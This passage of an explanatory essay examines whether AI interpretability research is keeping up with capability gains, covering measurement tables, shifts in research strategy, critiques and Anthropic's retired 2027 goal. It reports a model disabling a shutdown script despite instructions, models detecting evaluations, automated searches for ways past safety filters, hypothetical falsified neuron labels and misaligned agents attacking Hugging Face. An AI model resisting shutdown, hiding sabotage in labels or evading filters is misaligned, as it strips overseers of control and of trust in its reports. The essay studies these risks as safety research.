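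| May 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet | Under 3 months | At least 65% of the variance in the activations |
| June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | 15 months | Predictions worth a tenth of GPT-4's training compute |
| March 2025 | Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months | About a quarter of the prompts tried |
| September 2025 | Suppressing the sense of being tested | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | One tendency |
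| April 2026 | Autoencoder and activation verbalizer | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Selected incidents |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 months | At most 10% of the variance in the activations |

The delay fell from more than five years to nothing, mostly because developers began to use the tools on their own models before release. The change is real, but the table understates the delay behind the frontier, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were never Anthropic's strongest models. Short delays also occurred earlier. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2014 that visualised what the layers of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had learned to detect.

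The last column shows no comparable trend. Its entries are in different units, and the tools applied soonest to the newest models were used to answer the narrowest questions. Anyone can run a probe on a new model within days, but this is weak evidence of how well they understand it.

Another way to judge progress is to compare explanations of the same behaviour over time. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. In 2025 Gao and colleagues explained how a sparse model handles quotation marks and brackets, and used the bracket circuit to predict an error nobody had looked for. In ten years, researchers had gone from finding neurons that seemed related to a behaviour to testing the mechanism behind it, but the behaviours still involved punctuation.

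On the strictest reading, the delay is long and growing. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, wrote in December 2025 that better metrics and steady work on them "could get to an interpretable GPT-1". OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so even that goal was already seven and a half years behind the frontier.

### Why the two series have no common unit

AI capability has better measures than interpretability does. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

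| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not compared here |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No published figure | 167 |

The first two horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. The third comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. The index scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and, for the newest model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

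Even these two measures use different units. Horizons can be compared as ratios, and GPT-5's is about 60 times GPT-4's. The index has an arbitrary zero, so only differences between its scores are meaningful, and it can't be used to say that Astra is "a third more capable" than GPT-4.

With some assumptions, a model's age can be converted into a capability gap. METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while more recent estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, are close to four months. At the older rate, a method that arrives 15 months late is applied to a model with about a quarter of the current horizon, and at the newer rate, about one thirteenth. A field whose delay stayed constant would therefore be falling further behind in capability.

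This converts only the model's age, though, and leaves out how much of the model anyone understands. A common unit would require testing the capability of the understood part alone. Researchers would replace everything they couldn't explain with noise or averages, run the altered model on the same tasks as the full model and compare the scores. The 2024 test of GPT-4's dictionary came close to this, but the dictionary rebuilt the activations automatically, whether or not anyone could say what its features meant.

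Gao proposes the stricter version in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone explains when each feature is active, a simulator produces activations from those explanations alone, and these replace the real activations. If the model still works, the explanations contain the information it needs. He reports that on the strongest metrics of this kind, every existing technique scores "precisely zero". A score of zero every year can't show whether the field is nearly there or has barely started, so the rate of progress can't be measured on the standard that matters most.

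Some writers compare forecasts instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025) compares an estimate of five to ten years for understanding model internals with a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027. On those dates, interpretability would arrive three to eight years after human-level AI. But the memo attributes the five-to-ten-year estimate to "AI companies" when its only source is Amodei's essay, and its 2027 date is an early one. The gap is the difference between two guesses and doesn't measure the pace of either field.

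### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Researchers' changes of mind are also evidence about pace, since they know which of their hopes failed. Neel Nanda helped produce the best early result, the account of how a neural network does modular addition by rotation. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this work had made him think researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. By the time of the interview, he had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a medium one.

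Nanda gave several reasons for his team's change of strategy in December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and he said he learned little in the first half of that year because the team was measuring reconstruction error. Lower error counted as better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more once it compared the features with simpler tools on practical tasks.

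Better models also changed what was worth studying. A year earlier, no model had recognised tests as tests often enough for anyone to investigate the problem. And the team thought AGI might come soon, which favours work that can help with systems like current ones.

The team now starts from a real goal, such as stopping a model from detecting that it is being tested, and picks a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress toward it. Researchers try the easiest method first. They may follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to a result they can test.

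One investigation explained why a model resisted shutdown without examining its internal activations. In the test, a model solving math problems in a command-line environment learned that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction to put first. When the prompt said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

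Some researchers objected that asking every project for a route to impact discourages the work that leads to breakthroughs, since Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be for. Nanda's team accepted that this might be true and that part of the field should continue open-ended work, but argued that too many people were already doing it.

Nanda still wants more people to work on interpretability. He has only given up on guaranteeing that a model isn't deceptive, which he compares to guaranteeing that a person will never betray anyone.

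### The reply from the ambitious programme

Gao's essay, which he presents as his own opinion and not OpenAI's, is the most direct reply. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each printout rules out some possibilities and may suggest a false one. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often discover several wrong assumptions at once. A similarly complete view of a model would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model is either honest or pretending to be.

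He also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a trick does. If developers don't know why a safeguard works, they can't tell which change to the next model will break it.

As evidence that the programme is progressing, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with circuits in sparse models. The newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, while the older one needed over two dozen heads of 64 channels each. They also pass a slightly harder test. Gao concedes that the comparison is uneven because his group trained its models to be readable and GPT-2 small is an ordinary model. He attributes slow progress on stricter metrics partly to incentives, because a paper that meets a tougher standard on a simpler behaviour looks less impressive than earlier papers.

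One critic, commenting on the essay, doubted that the goal makes sense, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all. The critic argued that looking up only the part relevant to a question, as Gao's supporters might suggest, would not be enough, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is the exclusion problem again, which Gao's essay does not solve. Another commenter defended the programme because pragmatic methods are limited by the problem Yudkowsky described with training against a detector. Someone who understood the cause of a warning signal could correct that cause directly.

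Anthropic's researchers work on both sides of this divide. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described their research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first obstacle to clear. Gao counts attribution graphs as part of the ambitious programme, and says they give up some rigour so that they can be applied to frontier models. Anthropic also ran the suppression experiment that Nanda admires most. In such work, its researchers tend to explore freely and then check their findings with a measurable task.

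Goodfire has made the most optimistic case, which also promotes its own products. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can record everything and repeat any experiment. It also notes that few people have tried, guessing that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. In a later essay, Goodfire proposes using interpretability to steer training itself, which it calls intentional design. This would require interpretability tools that are robust to training, a capability near the top of Hubinger's tree.

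One result supports the hope that people could learn from systems more capable than themselves. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers had extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters through selected positions. He knows of no other example, and thinks chess was probably easier than most subjects.

### The case against making it a priority

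Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that the whole bottom-up approach is mistaken, and compare it to predicting the weather by following molecules or understanding a friend by following neurons. A large model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that any explanation of it could be both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp.

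They also point to the field's record, including the heat maps of influential pixels that Rudin had criticised, the effort the Chinchilla study spent on one narrow skill, and Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. They prefer a top-down approach, which looks for patterns of activity across a whole layer that are associated with a concept such as honesty and uses them to monitor or steer the model. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

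The argument from size is strong against complete explanations but weak against detection, because researchers can find that one direction in a model's activations predicts dangerous requests without compressing the whole model. The critics would agree, and the dispute on this point has narrowed since they wrote. The suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied partly on a method close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. They and Nanda now disagree mostly about how much to spend on the remaining basic science.

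In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic complained that current work explained little of models' performance but admitted that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail. If Goodfire's count is right, weak results could mean that the problem is hard or that too few people are working on it. The Federation of American Scientists takes the second view, and concludes that the United States should fund more research and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses.

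Google DeepMind's experience in 2024 counts somewhat against this conclusion, because its team was well equipped and still lacked a useful measure of progress. A measure that researchers could use to decide which work to continue would help more than additional money.

### Handing the work to AI

The hope that AI will do interpretability work comes from the amount of labelling involved. Llama-3.1-8B has about 918,000 neuron poles. At five minutes each, labelling them would take one person about 38 working years, and frontier models are far larger. AI systems already write millions of labels, and Goodfire said in 2025 that it was using agents internally for interpretability research.

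Labels are the easy part. When agents had to investigate, as in the auditing games, their results were mixed.

Automation has worked very well on the related task of finding ways past AI safety filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of dated goals, the company built a system that searches for ways past its filters against biological weapons. It compared the system with outside testers competing for rewards, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the testers had weeks or months.

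The system could improve because it could see whether each attempt got past the filter. An agent looking for an unknown aim gets no such signal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes another project, in which the company reviewed a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with its published principles for Claude, aiming for conflicts that Claude itself could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a later run flagged nothing at all. The data may have been clean, or the review may have missed the same problems as the earlier checks.

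Automated researchers also speed up capability work, which has scores that an agent can try to raise. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made those ratings. Automation closes the gap only if it helps interpretability more than it helps capabilities. While the strict metrics remain at zero, an agent would have to improve a weaker one, such as reconstruction error, and could do so without explaining anything better.

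Developers would also have to trust what the agents wrote. Suppose a model labels 1.3 million neurons, the number of explanations that Neuronpedia published in November, and deliberately falsifies 20. A person who checks 1,000 random labels has about a 1.5% chance of seeing any of the 20. Honest mistakes are easier to estimate from a sample because they are common and scattered, while deliberate errors would be limited to the few neurons that mattered.

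It helps to use tests that don't depend on the label's writer, such as simulation and intervention, but a label that is wrong only on rare inputs could pass both. A labeller from another developer would be less likely to share the model's faults, although most developers don't give competitors access to their activations.

Nanda suggests that if developers can be fairly confident that one generation of AI systems isn't sabotaging them, they can use it to examine the next. He added that this might not work, and errors would accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of being trustworthy when the previous one was, there would be about a 77% chance that the first five were all trustworthy. The method is most useful when the first system is weak enough for people to check unaided, which gets harder to arrange with every month of progress in AI capabilities.

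### What became of the 2027 goal

Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported that the headline goal of Amodei's essay was to reliably detect most model problems. Anthropic's current roadmap does not include that goal. The goals it listed on 19 October 2026 include stronger security by July 2027, automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by January 2027, and two policy proposals, and none of them concerns interpretability.

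Anthropic's closest commitment to the standard in Amodei's essay was part of an alignment goal with a target date of 1 October 2026. The company undertook to use interpretability in its assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the rest of the commitment on assessments but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that there might not be enough time to apply the tools to a new model before its release. The standard was also lower than Amodei's, since a method can add some signal and still miss most problems.

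Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October. Its review says that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appears in all recent system cards. The company had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. The review doesn't say whether interpretability provided evidence that behavioural tests did not, although the suppression experiments are a reasonable example of this. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals are most effective and will publish more. The roadmap doesn't mention the 2027 goal.

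Its timing has become awkward because, in the same document, Anthropic calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI.

Amodei's proposals have shifted from speeding up interpretability to slowing down AI. The three steps he proposed in September were evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among democratic countries, and worldwide coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI progress. Amodei still lists "how well we can look inside" a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it, but none of his steps or principles sets a target for interpretability.

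He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. An extra two years from that point would end in 2029, a year before the earliest date he gave for a true "MRI for AI".
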